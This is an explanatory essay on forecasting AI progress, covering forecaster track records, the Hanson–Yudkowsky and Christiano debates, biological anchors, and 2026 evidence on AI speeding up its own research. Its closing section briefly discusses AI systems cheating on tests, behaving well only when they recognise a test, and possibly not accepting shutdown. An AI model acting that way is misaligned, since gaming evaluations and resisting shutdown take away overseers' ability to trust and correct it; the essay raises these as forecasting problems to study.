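Superforecasters and specialists both predicted too little AI progress, and superforecasters were further off. Their skill at forecasting elections and wars didn't carry over to AI, perhaps because predictions of little change are usually right in those areas. But this comparison rests on four questions that all depend on the pace of AI, so it is almost a single test. Across all the tournament's resolved questions, superforecasters did about as well as specialists.

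Trend lines have also been too low, but by less. The institute's straight line for language models on ForecastBench was probably only a few months late in predicting a tie with superforecasters. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models predicted 168 for mid-November 2026, when the record was 174. The comparison is unfair, because the trend-followers forecast later and over shorter periods. MATH was also so new in 2021 that there was no trend to extend.

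### Inside and outside views

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated AI forecasting at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. They disagreed about whether to rely on an outside view, which forecasts from what happened in similar cases, or an inside view, which reasons from how the particular case works.

Hanson took the outside view and still expected enormous change. *Economics of the Singularity* (2008) estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. If another shift brought a similar jump, the economy would double somewhere between once a week and once a month. Hanson expected the gains to spread across many firms and didn't think one AI system would race ahead of the rest of the world.

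Yudkowsky replied that farming and industry had not changed human brains, while an AI could improve its own intelligence. On this view, no past case is similar enough to rely on. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's concepts were new and untested on other data. This is a strong objection, because plausible economic theories have often failed such tests. But Hanson's own forecast rests on two past transitions, which are too few to establish a track record.

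#### Smooth or abrupt

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepts that AI may transform the economy but expects the change to be gradual at first. Christiano argues that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. Competing companies will pursue large, easy gains, so progress should have few sudden jumps. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Even this "gradual" change would be very fast, since doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year.

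Yudkowsky thinks smooth progress in what goes into AI can produce abrupt changes in what comes out. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains, but only humans have built rockets. A pile of uranium does almost nothing until each splitting atom sets off, on average, at least one more.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a question on which they disagreed and chose whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In early 2022, Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. An AI reached gold in 2025, which favours Yudkowsky, but only by about two to one. The progress leading up to it fits Christiano's view better. A Google DeepMind system had come within one point of gold in 2024, so AI improved faster than Christiano expected but without the sudden jump that Yudkowsky's theory allows.

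#### Trends with a theory attached

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* combined trends with theoretical arguments. Cotra extended trends in computing prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency to estimate how much computing power developers could use in each future year. Cotra then used comparisons with biology to estimate how much they would need for AI that transforms the economy. The raw comparisons ranged from about 10²⁴ calculations, for one human lifetime of learning, to about 10⁴¹, for all of evolution. Cotra weighed these and other comparisons to reach a median date of about 2050 for such AI, then moved it to about 2040 in 2022.

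Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that computers may use calculations so differently from brains that comparing the two reveals little about what AI needs. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict machines with human abilities by about 2010.

The arithmetic supports Yudkowsky's complaint. If usable computing power grows tenfold every two years, the 17 factors of ten between the two extreme comparisons amount to 34 years, so even a perfect forecast of computing power would leave the date very uncertain. But Cotra did spread the probability across the comparisons, an honest way to handle a theory with an unknown parameter. Yudkowsky's criticism weakens confidence in the date but doesn't offer a better method for choosing one.

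#### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's abilities in tests are a separate question from its effects on the economy. Businesses have to build products, check that they are safe, and reorganise work around them. Factories took about 40 years to gain the full benefit of electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades for similar reasons.

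Their forecast is mainly about use, so a record score can't refute it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives them some support. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none, including the two that top Epoch's index, met the standard the organisation sets for employees. But the comparison with electricity is also a theoretical choice. Someone who expects AI to do the reorganising itself would choose a comparison that implies faster change, and a test at one organisation can't settle which comparison is right.

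### Did progress speed up in 2026?

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 was above the trend for reasoning models, but caution that it is only one data point. Epoch AI's 90% range for that week ran from about 164 to 174, so the score was at the upper end. Epoch AI has since changed how it calculates scores, which moved them by about one point on average, so it is unclear whether the score was just inside or just outside the range.

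Over a short period, a single result can look like a change of pace. From June to November 2026, the record rose by about 27 points a year, nearly double the earlier pace. If Fable 5.2 had only matched the previous record of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra, the rate would have been about 16 points a year.

METR had much better evidence, because its staff worked with internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, from August to October 2026. METR was free to publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

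EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of the index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the speed-up, so if the pace doubled, AI's help alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

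The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic's earlier progress was slow by comparison, which makes its later speed-up look larger. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes another possible reason for the difference, which is that Anthropic tunes its models less to the tests than its rivals do.

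By contrast, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's Gemini 4 Argon model also scored above trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. In late November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026).

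#### Feedback, or ordinary trend error?

Theories of feedback predict that better AI will speed up AI research, which will produce better AI. But progress can also speed up for other reasons. Reasoning models more than doubled the index's rate of growth in 2024, when AI could do little research. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored almost 6 points above the company's trend. Anthropic interviewed the staff responsible and found that they had made the main advances without significant help from AI.

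Suppose that before November a forecaster gave a 60% chance to a steady trend, 25% to a speed-up from ordinary causes, and 15% to a speed-up from feedback. Suppose a score of at least 174 had a 5% chance under the steady trend and a 40% chance under either kind of speed-up. After seeing the score, the forecaster should give the three explanations about 16%, 53% and 32%. The score makes the steady trend much less likely, but leaves the odds of an ordinary speed-up over feedback at five to three.

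Telling those two apart requires evidence about how researchers work, and METR's is the best so far. Its staff checked whether faster growth in training compute explained the acceleration and were confident it didn't. They still had no decisive evidence of AI's role, and Anthropic's employees disagreed about it. In informal polls, some estimated a speed-up of as much as 12 times, but METR gave these answers little weight because people had thought about them only briefly.

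An industry's total revenue can grow faster each year even when no company's growth rate rises. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that OpenAI's revenue had been multiplying by three to four each year and Anthropic's by about ten. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the total grows faster. If two companies start with revenues of 9 and 1 and keep multiplying them by 3.5 and 10 each year, the total multiplies by 4.2 in the first year and 6.6 in the third. An index that tracks the leading company can accelerate in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

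An "intelligence explosion" also needs more than some feedback. Suppose research would run at a pace of 1 without AI's help, and each extra unit of pace improves AI enough to add another r units. If r is below 1, the pace eventually settles at

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the speed-up settles at a factor of 2, which is METR's estimate. With r = 0.9 it settles at 10, and with r at 1 or above it never settles. A doubling could therefore be the full speed-up or an early stage of a much larger one. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration within a year, which is a reason not to assume that the speed-up will stop at 2.

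Researchers who accept that AI is helping can disagree widely about r. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. That is a high probability for someone whose median date for full automation was 2040.

Forecasters predicting a test score a year or two ahead should give the trend most of the weight, with a wide range around it that leaves more room for faster progress than for slower. Theory should count for more as the horizon grows, because forecasters need it to judge whether spending, computing power and feedback can continue. They can also include theory in the forecast directly. A forecaster who thinks a pace of 14 points a year and one of 28 are equally likely should expect 21 rather than pick the more persuasive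 argument.

### Questions with no trend to extend

Some of the most important questions about AI can't be answered by extending a trend or assuming no change, because there is no data to start from. For example, nobody has measured what goals systems more capable than people would have, or whether they would accept being switched off, since such systems don't yet exist.

Forecasters can still look for comparison cases, but they need a theory to choose them. People have bred dogs to be friendly and useful, which suggests that selection can produce the behaviour breeders want. Humans evolved a taste for sugar, which helped them survive when food was scarce but now makes many of them ill, which suggests that selected behaviour can become harmful in new conditions. Which case an advanced AI resembles more depends on how training shapes its goals and how much its later situation differs from training.

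Meehl's death rate raised a similar problem, because it depended on whether one grouped him by his age, his heart valve or his daily walk. But an actuary could look up how long people in each group had lived. The AI comparisons have no such records, so calling one of them the outside view doesn't make it more empirical than a theoretical argument.

Researchers can measure how often existing models do things like cheat on a test, and plot the rate over time. A forecaster who extends that trend to more capable systems has to assume that behaviour in tests remains a good guide to behaviour elsewhere. If models learn to recognise tests, they may behave well only during them. The measured rate could then fall while the real problem gets worse, and forecasters couldn't tell this from the trend alone.

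The lack of data doesn't make the available theories reliable. The monetary models of exchange rates were plausible and well worked out, and economists learned only by testing them that they were wrong about much of what they were built to explain. Theories about AI goals deserve more weight if they also predict something measurable in today's systems, such as which kinds of training increase cheating, and those predictions come true on AI models that the theories' proponents hadn't yet seen.
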